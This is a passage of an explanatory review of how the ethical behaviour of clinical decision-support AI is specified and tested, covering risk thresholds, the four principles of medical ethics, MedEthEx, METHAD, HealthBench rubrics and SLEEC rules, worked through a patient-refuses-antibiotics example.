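# How the ethical behaviour of clinical decision-support AI is specified and checked, scenario by scenario

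## Where ethical choices arise in clinical decision support

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score, an alert or a recommended treatment. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first computer-based systems to the 1970s. In the typical system it describes, the software matches the patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents the result to the clinician, who makes the decision. By 2017 about 40% of US hospitals had advanced systems of this kind. These systems check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, remind staff of overdue tests, suggest diagnoses and propose treatments.

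Much of the advice that clinical decision-support software gives rests on medical fact. Some of it also rests on judgements such as whether a longer life matters more than a more comfortable one, or whether a missed cancer is worse than a needless operation. Medical evidence cannot settle such questions, but the software still has to produce an output, so the people who built or configured it have answered them, knowingly or not. One way to answer them knowingly is to go through specific clinical situations with clinicians and ethicists, record what the system should do in each, and compare the record with the medical profession's codes of ethics.

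### Rules, predictors and language models

The oldest systems run on IF-THEN rules that people write from guidelines, published evidence or local practice. Sutton and colleagues describe one in an intensive care unit that prompted nurses to measure blood glucose according to a local protocol. Episodes of dangerously low glucose became less frequent afterwards. Anyone who can read such a rule can see why the prompt appeared. But a rule works only if the information it needs is recorded in the right place. Another system was meant to ensure that patients without a spleen, who are prone to infections, got their vaccinations. It relied on the "problem list" in the patient's record, but that list omitted the removal of the spleen for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned it.

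A trained predictor is a formula that turns a patient's data into the probability of an outcome. An algorithm derives the formula from past patients' records by finding how factors such as age and laboratory values are associated with that outcome. Ethical questions often depend on a patient's personality, life situation or cultural background. Heyen and Salloch (2021), in *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support*, warn that such predictors cannot fully take these facts into account.

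Language models, the newest kind, take in and produce free text. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of these models into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, people write example answers and rank the model's outputs, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. This group can be small, as with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for which about 40 contractors did the work. Whoever uses the finished model can steer it further with a written instruction.

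Products combine rules, predictors and language models. For example, a hospital may write a rule that raises an alert whenever a predictor's score passes a threshold, and a language model may then draft the explanation.

### Where value judgements enter

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019) distinguish diagnosis, which they regard as mainly statistical prediction, from the choice of treatment, which requires a conversation about the patient's values and goals. This distinction no longer holds once a system acts on a prediction.

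Using a predictor involves an ethical choice because somebody has to set the threshold, the predicted probability at which the system raises an alert. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* describes a model that estimates the risk of death after injury. At one threshold, the model flagged 56 of the 67 patients who died and raised 128 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it flagged 31 of them and raised 10 false alarms. The choice between the two depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each correctly predicted death.

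Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how to make the trade-off between missed disease and unnecessary treatment explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *C* the harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treatment does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *B*). Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill: 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they find and treat it, and 5 if they operate on a benign tumour. So *B* is 95 − 15 = 80, *C* is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

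Minimising the number of misclassified patients in the same dataset would give a threshold of 31%, but this method tacitly assumes that missing a cancer is no worse than operating needlessly. Of 1,000 patients like those in the dataset, about 410 would have cancer. At the 6% threshold, doctors would miss about 8 of them and operate on about 230 women who had no cancer. At 31%, they would miss about 49 and operate needlessly on about 90. It is also possible to work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that using a threshold of 0.1 means treating getting a positive case right as nine times as important as getting a negative case right.

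Who chooses the alert threshold varies. In the programme that *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes, the developers show the clinical team how many alerts each threshold would produce and how many cases it would catch. The team then chooses a threshold, also considering its own workload. This is reasonable because too many alerts also do harm. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that clinicians ignore between 49% and 96% of the medication alerts that interrupt their work.

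Choosing the outcome by which a system ranks treatments is a second value judgement. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid the side effects of chemotherapy could not influence that ranking, and she and her doctor could only react to it afterwards. Simpler software involves the same kind of choice. Yu and colleagues give the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test, which until 2021 included an adjustment for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force recommended a new equation that balanced accuracy against equity.

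With language models, the ethical judgement is often made in the default recommendation, the answer the model gives when nobody has specified whose interests count. Yu and colleagues imagine a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency, and whose parents, doctor and insurer might all weigh growth-hormone injections differently. They instructed GPT-4 to consider the same case from each of these perspectives in turn. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports a talk by Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, on a case in which the patient and the facts stayed the same but the model's advice changed with the frame of reference.

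Without such an instruction, each model's answers are fairly consistent, but different models agree less reliably. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each. In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models yes-or-no questions about 60 ethics cases, and any two models gave the same answer about 79% of the time. Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, endorsed the proposed action in 17% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the other four. A hospital that chooses a model therefore also chooses, to some extent, a set of ethical leanings, and it has had little information to guide that choice. Basu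 (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, notes that a symposium had proposed labels to disclose the values in clinical AI before anyone had the data to fill them in.

The last ethical choice is how the system responds when a patient refuses treatment. An alert that reappears until somebody orders the drug pushes towards treatment, while one that stops after a single refusal pushes away from it. Showing no alert is also an ethical choice. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) observe in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a machine's decision not to act has a moral side too.

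### The four principles

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for these conflicts, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out. It consists of four principles:

- respect for autonomy: honouring the patient's own wishes
- beneficence: acting in the patient's best interest
- non-maleficence: avoiding foreseeable harm
- justice: balancing individual and public goods fairly

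Each is a *prima facie* obligation, meaning it binds unless another obligation outweighs it in the case at hand. These obligations routinely conflict, and Chandak and colleagues stress that the framework deliberately does not rank them.

In theory the principles are unranked, but in practice autonomy often comes first. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, write that autonomy holds a pivotal position and often takes precedence when the principles conflict. This is compatible with the theory, because autonomy does not always take precedence, but it leaves software designers with a choice. A designer who always puts autonomy first has a simple rule that will sometimes be wrong, while one who refuses to rank the principles has a list of things to consider and still needs a rule for deciding between them.

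### The refusal case

In an old example from machine ethics, an adult with a dangerous infection declines antibiotics that would very probably cure it, and the system must advise the clinician. Suppose a predictor estimates her risk of death at 30% without treatment and 3% with it. Those estimates, her temperature and her blood results are the same in all three variants of the example.

In the religious variant, she refuses because of a belief she has held for years. She understands that she may die and can explain her decision. The usual answer in medical ethics is to accept her refusal. The system should advise the clinician to make sure she understands the risk, ask whether her belief allows some other treatment, keep her comfortable, and then stop pressing. Autonomy is the main reason, though beneficence may also lend some support when care over a lifetime is considered. Ethics guidance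 from the University of Colorado warns that doctors who fail to take unusual beliefs seriously can lose their patients' trust, and may discourage people who hold such beliefs from seeking care when they need it.

In the rumour variant, she refuses because a neighbour told her, falsely, that this antibiotic has killed several people. Here the clinician should press her, at least by correcting the rumour and asking again. Beneficence and autonomy hardly conflict here, because her refusal is based on a mistake about what the drug would do to her. If she understands the correction and still refuses, the case begins to resemble the religious variant.

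In the capacity variant, she is drowsy and her reasons for refusing change from one minute to the next, so she may be unable to make the decision. Mental capacity is the ability to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice, and a severe infection can impair it. Before accepting her refusal or arguing with it, the clinician should urgently assess her capacity and look for a relative or other surrogate who knows what she would want. If treatment can't be delayed until the assessment is done, what to do is harder to decide and depends partly on local law.

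Justice has little bearing on this case unless the infection is contagious or the patient occupies the last intensive-care bed, when it may matter a great deal.

A predictor that receives only her temperature and blood results must give the same output in all three variants, because its input is the same. If it recommends a treatment decision, it will be wrong in at least two of them. An output that gives only her risk of death is correct in all three, but it leaves the ethical question to the clinician. A language model could in principle tell the variants apart from the clinical notes, if they record more than "patient declines antibiotics".

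### From scenarios to a specification

An ethical specification is a statement, precise enough to test, of how the system should respond where values are at stake. "Respect autonomy" is not precise enough for a programmer to work out what the system should do for any of these patients. For the religious variant, a specification might read: "When an adult with capacity refuses treatment on a settled belief, and has been told the risk of death, advise the clinician to record the refusal and offer alternatives, and do not repeat the recommendation."

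Engineers apply two separate checks to such a statement. Verification tests whether the system meets its specification, while validation tests whether the specification and the system serve their purpose. Suppose the specification read "After two refusals, stop recommending treatment." Testers could quickly verify that the system complied fully, but it would still abandon the delirious patient in the capacity variant. Verification would not reveal this fault because it is in the specification.

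The scenario-by-scenario procedure is a way of writing specifications that might pass both checks. It starts with choosing scenarios. A scenario describes a clinical situation in which the system must respond and more than one response could be defended. Good scenarios are hard to write. Chandak and colleagues, who wanted to measure the priorities of doctors and models rather than specify a system, had a language model draft dilemmas from cases in the medical literature, with the requirement that neither option be better on every principle. One physician then approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second judged it without seeing the first one's verdict. They rejected 60 of the 110 drafts, and nearly half of the 50 they kept had been edited by physicians. Scenarios also need enough detail. Those of Mitsuyama and colleagues have a median length of 18 words, which is enough to say that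 a patient refuses antibiotics for religious reasons but leaves almost no room for what she understands or how long she has held her belief.

The next step is to ask experts for the right response and for their reasons. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about hypothetical decision-support systems and found that the physicians argued from what they took to be the proper role of a doctor or a machine, and almost never from named principles such as beneficence or autonomy. Somebody else may therefore have to translate their reasons into principles, and people do this differently. When eight physicians independently labelled the options in Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each principle, pairs of them gave the same label 59% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a principle was at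 stake, rather than whether the option promoted or violated it. Given this variation, it seems wise to keep the experts' own words next to the labels.

The team then writes the agreed response down in testable form and generalises it to patients not yet discussed. This generalisation can easily go wrong. The rumour variant shows that the system should not accept every refusal from an adult who speaks clearly, although the religious variant alone might suggest that rule. The team can also check the experts' answer against an outside source such as a professional code, a medical body's published statement of doctors' duties (for example, the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics). If the answer and the code conflict, at least one of them should be reconsidered. Finally, the team tests the system, preferably on scenarios not used to write the specification, and revises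 whatever failed, which may be the software, the wording or the original judgement.

People who accept this procedure in outline can still disagree about which part of it should have authority. Some would derive general rules from cases that experts have judged. Others would have clinicians, lawyers and ethicists write the rules directly, or would take the profession's code as the standard. Still others hold that the software should have no fixed values of its own and should leave the choice to the clinician and the patient. Tolmeijer and colleagues use an older division of machine ethics into bottom-up approaches, which learn from examples, and top-down approaches, which begin from a theory. Deriving rules from judged cases is roughly bottom-up, and using expert rules or a professional code is roughly top-down. Leaving the choice to the clinician and the patient fits neither category.

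## Generalising from cases that experts have judged

Experienced clinicians can often tell what should happen to a particular patient even when they can't state the principle behind that judgement. In the refusal case, a good clinician would probably accept the religious patient's decision, but would correct the rumour the other patient had heard from a neighbour before accepting that refusal. It is much harder to write a rule in advance that separates these two patients and also gives the right answer for the next one. The Ghent physicians whom Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed hardly used named principles.

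If experts are surer about cases than about principles, it makes sense for a machine to start from the cases. Software already learns to recognise tumours this way. Pathologists label images of tissue as healthy or abnormal, and an algorithm finds the pattern without being given a definition of a tumour. In the case-based view of ethics, experts decide what is right in a set of scenarios, and a learning algorithm looks for a general pattern that fits their answers and extends to new patients.

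The argument is strong in medicine because the four principles are not ranked. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who had earlier proposed a similar list of duties, told people to use their intuition when duties conflict. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing by calling the duty that supports it the most important. Judged cases make this harder, because anyone who accepts one fully informed refusal must also accept the next or point to a relevant difference between the patients.

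The view also allows experts to be wrong about some cases. Anderson and colleagues use the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people draw a principle from the cases they are sure of, try it on further cases, and revise it when it gives an answer they cannot accept.

### MedEthEx and its four training cases

Anderson and colleagues first wrote a program that added up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause. They rejected this as a theory of ethics because it could justify killing one person to save five. Their next program, MedEthEx, still used numbers but scored each duty separately. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has rejected a recommended treatment and the clinician must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. The refusal case comes from MedEthEx.

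Each action receives a score for three of the four principles; justice plays no part in this dilemma. Non-maleficence runs from −2, when the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, to +2, when it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence has the same range and measures the patient's quality of life. Autonomy has three possible values: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the clinician doubts is fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. To be fully autonomous, a decision must rest on an adequate understanding of the situation and be free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

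The team trained MedEthEx on four cases. The scores below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a deadly infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Relief of some symptoms of a virus that will pass anyway, because of false rumours about the drug | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
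| Chemotherapy that would add a few fairly comfortable months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The verdicts in the last column came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the authors say reflect a general consensus. Three experts are a small panel, though these four verdicts are not very controversial.

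For each case, MedEthEx subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. The religious refusal gives −4 for non-maleficence, −4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and produces an example of a wrong ranking, so four cases give four right examples and four wrong ones. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a learning method that searches for logical conditions that cover every right example and no wrong one. It starts with one right example and sets a lower limit for each of the three differences, keeping the limits as low as it can without covering a wrong example. If some right examples are still uncovered, it adds another set of limits for them.

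Let *N*, *B* and *A* be one action's lead over the other in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In the rule that MedEthEx learned, the first action outranks the second if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *A* is at least 3
- *N* is at least −1, *B* is at least −3 and *A* is at least −1
- *N* is at least 1 and *A* is at least −2
- *B* is at least 3 and *A* is at least −2

As Anderson and colleagues put it, a clinician should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

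In the religious variant of the refusal case, *A* is 3, so the rule favours accepting the refusal. This is expected, because the variant is the first training case. In the rumour variant the stakes are identical, but the patient is misinformed, so accepting her refusal scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Trying again now leads by 4 in non-maleficence and 4 in beneficence and trails by only 2 in autonomy. This satisfies the third condition, so the program advises trying again. That advice is correct, and the program had to generalise to reach it, because the rumour variant was not a training case. MedEthEx cannot handle the capacity variant, because it assumes a competent patient and assessing capacity is not one of its two actions.

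The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The program learned a rule from four judged cases and generalised it to the other 14. Under this rule, it accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the others, in which there is no harm to prevent and little or no benefit to gain. It advises trying again in the remaining seven.

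A clinician could have written this rule in one sentence, but probably not by the obvious method of giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores. Anderson and colleagues rejected weights as too inexpressive, and two of their own cases show why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A weighted sum matches the experts' judgement on the religious refusal only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, which means *n* + *b* must be less than three-quarters of *a*. It matches their judgement on the chemotherapy refusal only if 2*n* + 2*b* is greater than 2*a*, which means *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The experts treated a fully autonomous refusal as final whatever was at stake, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

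The rule becomes unreliable when it is applied to dilemmas other than the one it was derived from. In all 18 cases, preventing harm and doing good both favour trying again. Suppose a doctor is choosing between a safe drug and a riskier, more effective one, and autonomy is equal on both sides. If the safe drug leads by 2 in non-maleficence and trails by 4 in beneficence, it ranks higher under the third condition, but the effective drug ranks higher under the fourth. More judged cases could remove this contradiction, but someone would have to notice that they were missing.

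A more basic worry is that people have to make much of the ethical judgement before the rule applies. The religious patient's case differs from the misinformed patient's by a single digit, which a person has to enter. Anderson and colleagues planned for this with an interface that converts the user's answers to questions into scores. But ethicists have to supply the knowledge behind those questions, so this part of the system does not come from judged cases.

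Anderson and Anderson (2014) address part of this problem with a successor program, GenEth, which no longer fixes the list of duties in advance. The program starts with no ethical knowledge, and an ethicist enters cases one at a time, naming the features that matter in each. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must change a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale. For example, an ethicist who described both refusal-case patients only as "refuses a life-saving antibiotic" would get a contradiction and have to add something about the patients' understanding. Anderson and Anderson's worked example concerns when a car should take control from its driver. They checked GenEth's principles with an "ethical Turing test", which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists.

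### METHAD and the casebooks

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics. They wanted it to handle many kinds of dilemma, including the treatment of minors, requests for futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support. They knew of only one earlier attempt to build such an adviser, MedEthEx, which had not got beyond an early prototype.

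The team decided against logical rules of the MedEthEx kind because such rules allow only true or false, while ethics committees often reach more qualified conclusions. A rule set that covered every interacting factor would also be long and convoluted. Deep neural networks can represent almost any pattern, but they need far more cases than anyone had collected, and nobody could have seen how they weighed autonomy. The team chose a fuzzy cognitive map, which falls somewhere between logical rules and neural networks.

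A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of named quantities, called nodes, joined by weighted connections. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is of age, while others stand for the principles. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by the weights of the connections, and an S-shaped function maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. This repeats until the values settle. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

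Meier and colleagues put most of their effort into turning principles into inputs. For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment should lengthen the patient's life and improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. The user also describes what would happen without treatment, since an extra month may matter much more to some patients than to others, and sets a slider to show whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, the user similarly enters possible losses, their likelihood, and the patient's willingness to take the risk. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's decisional capacity on a four-step scale. If capacity is impaired, the user adds how closely an advance directive fits the situation, or how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. They left justice out because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources,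 and practice differs widely between countries.

The team took the judged cases from seven published casebooks. It had also considered court rulings and public surveys, but what is legal is not always ethical, and surveys cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. Where a casebook gave no preferred solution, the institute's ethics team entered the decision it thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. This produced 69 cases, to which the team added copies made by changing one value at a time.

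A genetic algorithm then searched for the weights. It started from random guesses, kept those that produced recommendations closest to the experts' answers, recombined them and introduced occasional random changes. Meier and colleagues tested METHAD by repeatedly training it on two-thirds of the cases and trying it on the remaining third. They counted any output of 0.5 or more as approval. On that basis, METHAD's recommendations matched the experts' answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen ones.

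Agreement on unseen cases varied widely around the 75% average. It was 92% for patients' refusals of treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though there were only three mental-health cases. The measure is also crude, because an output of 0.45 counts as an error if the experts' answer was 0.6, while 0.55 counts as correct even if their answer was 1.

METHAD performed particularly poorly on cases where competent patients refuse very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its recommendation to treat them against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many of the training cases, a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects had coincided with treatment, and the algorithm did not learn that autonomy can override this. The same difficulty rules out simple weights for MedEthEx. The team reduced the error by adding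 variations in which autonomy decided the outcome. In a published example, METHAD's output first strongly favours a life-saving treatment, then shifts against it as the competent refusal takes effect in the network. The repair worked because the experts already knew the right answer. With an unfamiliar kind of dilemma, they might not have known where to add cases.

Meier and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They would need hundreds more cases to make the recommendations robust. If they had overlooked an important input, the algorithm would have attributed its influence to the inputs it did have. Its reasoning is still harder to follow than a good discussion among ethicists, and some ethicists reject the four principles as a basis altogether. METHAD also recommends only whether to treat. It cannot recommend correcting the patient who believes the rumour and asking her again, though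 whether to do so is what matters in her case. Meier and colleagues did not intend METHAD for unsupervised use and suggested that it might help to train medical students.

### Physician rubrics

MedEthEx and METHAD both needed someone to turn a patient's story into numbers. Language models can read the story directly and reply in prose, so experts now have to specify more than a single correct action. Developers use rubrics for this, each a list of weighted criteria, usually written by physicians, for scoring a system's answer to one scenario.

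The best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and that some of the conversations are synthetic while others come from people trying to find models' weaknesses. Each conversation ends with a message that the model must answer and has its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

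A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if meeting it would mislead or endanger the user. According to TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench*, a model judge based on GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and each conversation receives a score between 0 and 1. In the version given in *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), the judge adds up the points for the criteria that the answer meets, including any penalties, and divides by the total of the positive points. Results below 0 count as 0.

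Suppose a physician wrote a rubric for the rumour variant. It might give 8 points for correcting the false belief about the antibiotic, 6 for advising the clinician to ask again afterwards and 4 for stating the risk of death, with a penalty of 9 for advising treatment without consent. An answer that corrected the rumour and advised asking again, but left out the risk, would score 14/18, or 78%. If it also advised treatment without consent, it would score 5/18, or 28%. The religious variant would need a different rubric, probably with a penalty for repeating the recommendation.

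Rubrics can therefore capture much more than MedEthEx's choice between two actions. They can reward an answer for how it breaks bad news or for a question it asks the clinician. The drawback is that nobody derives a general rule from them. MedEthEx's general rule was four lines long, and an ethicist could read it and object. Thousands of rubrics give a developer only separate verdicts, and any general pattern a model learns from them stays in its parameters.

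It is also unclear how much of HealthBench concerns ethics. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists the benchmark's seven themes: referring emergencies, asking for missing context, global health, working with health data, suiting the language to the reader's expertise, handling uncertainty and giving the right amount of detail. The criteria fall along five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. No theme or axis is specific to ethics, so the breakdown gives no count of ethical criteria. Some criteria surely have ethical content, since finding out why a patient refuses, for example, would count as asking for missing context. But a model could presumably reach a high total while handling refusals badly.

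Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. OpenAI reports 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for its later reasoning model o3, and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-5 scored 95.7%. Models may fail mainly on points that only one physician asked for, but criteria that physicians agree on may also be easier to meet.

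A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI now also reports scores adjusted for length. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists a June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 at 57.0% with this adjustment and 55.6% without it, with answers averaging 1,764 characters. Both scores are below GPT-5's 67.2%. Shorter answers or a change in the test set-up seem more likely to explain the drop than weaker medical knowledge. Either change would make comparisons between years unreliable.

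In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* describes conversations written by physicians and scoring with several levels of physician review. OpenAI reported that its new model for clinicians outscored human physicians on the test. According to a comparison by the software company Vellum, GPT-6 Astra had a length-adjusted score of 63.4% when it came out in September, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. The 63.4% needs some caution because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company revised Astra's HealthBench values on September 22 to correct for misconfigured evaluations.

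### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and researchers turn this feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. Nagar and colleagues describe the training process in more detail.

The researchers took records of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a large research database, and cut each record at a random point. The model in training is given only the part before the cut. A second language model is given the whole record and writes a question that a clinician might have faced at that moment, a reference answer supported by later events, and a rubric with weights from −10 to +10. For each question, the model in training produces four or eight answers, and a model judge scores them against the rubric. The training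 algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Four physicians checked the procedure by revising rubrics, grading answers and choosing between pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them.

The resulting model, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 84.9% on unseen hospital stays, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Rubric training produced the smaller part of the improvement, raising the original model's score from 75.3% to 78.0%. The rest came when the team merged the trained model's parameters with those of the original. The comparison with GPT-5 favours the trained model because Nagar and colleagues used the same scoring method for the reward and the test.

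Its answers also grew longer, to about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues think the reward pushed the model towards listing every clinical step. This thoroughness is often useful in a treatment plan but risky in ethical advice. An answer to the refusal case that recommended both accepting the decision and continuing to press the patient could earn points for both, unless the rubric penalised the wrong one.

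CLR-voyance uses the same five axes as HealthBench, so it has no separate category for ethics either. It also departs from the original case-based idea, because its rubrics depend on what a care team actually did, whereas MedEthEx learned from what experts thought was right after reflection. Nagar and colleagues excluded every stay after which the patient died or returned to hospital within two years, because they wanted examples of successful care. This is sensible if the question is how to adjust a dose, but it would leave out a patient who refused antibiotics for religious reasons and died, with doctors who rightly respected her decision. The data could still include a similar patient who recovered after her doctors wore her down until she agreed to treatment.

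### Clinicians as moral exemplars

Hindocha and Badea, in *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine* (2022), also defend on philosophical grounds learning from what clinicians do, and not only from their written verdicts. They argue that most work on ethical AI in healthcare has produced only high-level principles and value statements. They would instead build on virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do and holds that people become virtuous largely by following the example of virtuous people. Machine learning also works from examples, so the ethical quality of a medical system depends on whose example it follows, and they propose that it follow the clinician's. They therefore expect clinicians to keep a central role in the design, deployment and regulation of AI.

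There are some good reasons to have clinicians judge the cases. They have long practice with frightened, stubborn and confused patients, and they answer for their decisions to patients and their profession. Much of what they know about when to press a patient and when to stop is also hard to put into a rule, which is the original reason for starting from cases.

The obvious objection is that a machine that imitates clinicians will also copy their faults. For example, Meier and colleagues cite evidence that people who have not lived with a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have. A system that learned from clinicians' estimates would probably undervalue the lives of disabled patients too, in every hospital that used it, whereas an individual doctor's prejudice affects only that doctor's patients.

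Supporters of the case-based view have a good reply to part of this objection, which is that they can choose what the machine imitates. Verdicts that experts reach on a written case, with time to think and colleagues to argue with, should contain fewer lapses than the records of a busy ward. Designers can also take some questions away from the experts. METHAD lets patients help to enter their own quality of life and preferences, so a clinician's guess need not settle them. GenEth exposes verdicts that contradict each other, and Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. An ethicist who finds a bad rule in a GenEth principle can trace it to the bad verdict behind it, because each part of the principle is linked to the cases that produced it.

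This last safeguard is much weaker for a language model that has learned from hundreds of thousands of reviewed answers, since nobody can trace a piece of advice to the few reviews that shaped it. Even GenEth's check for contradictions cannot detect a fault that all the judges share. Suppose they all tend to doubt the reasons of patients with a psychiatric history, and so give +1 for autonomy to refusals that would earn +2 if they came from other patients. The learned rule will then recommend that clinicians keep pressing these patients. The program will report no contradiction, because the two groups' scores differ. An auditor could notice the pattern by comparing groups of patients, but would need a standard other than the judges' verdicts to call it a fault.

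## Writing rules with clinicians, lawyers and ethicists

A prejudice that all the judges share is easier to find in a written rule than in a collection of judged cases, where each verdict can look reasonable on its own. If software put more pressure on patients with a psychiatric history than on others, its rules might contain the words "unless the patient has a psychiatric history", and anyone who read them could object.

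The best argument for having people write the rules, instead of deriving them from cases, is that clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and patients can read explicit rules, argue about them and change them before the software advises on any patient. They can also amend one rule and leave the others as they are, whereas retraining a system on new cases may alter its advice on patients the change wasn't meant to affect.

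Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* that engineers can't settle moral disagreements by handing them to a machine, because people would then dispute the machine's right to decide. They want users, carers, health practitioners, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public to work out the rules together, and they accept that some conflicts will remain. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

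### From principles to rules

Researchers developed SLEEC rules for autonomous machines, so most of the examples are robots. Townsend and colleagues work through a robot that helps people dress. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses ALMI, a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The same steps could apply to software that only gives advice.

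The team begins by listing what the system can detect and do, because a rule about distressed patients is useless if the system cannot detect distress. Each capability also raises its own ethical questions. For example, a camera lets a robot notice that someone has fallen, but it threatens the privacy of everyone in the room.

Next, the team chooses the principles that matter for this system. Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross's seven duties, which include keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good. They add autonomy and privacy, and draw on law, professional codes and religious custom. Like Beauchamp and Childress, they don't rank the principles in general. When two principles conflict, the participants judge which is more important in that setting. In one example, similar to the refusal case, a person refuses medicine, so respecting her autonomy exposes her to harm.

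No sensor can detect autonomy, so the team then looks for a proxy that the system can detect. Townsend and colleagues suggest consent or assent, which the dressing robot can pick up through voice recognition.

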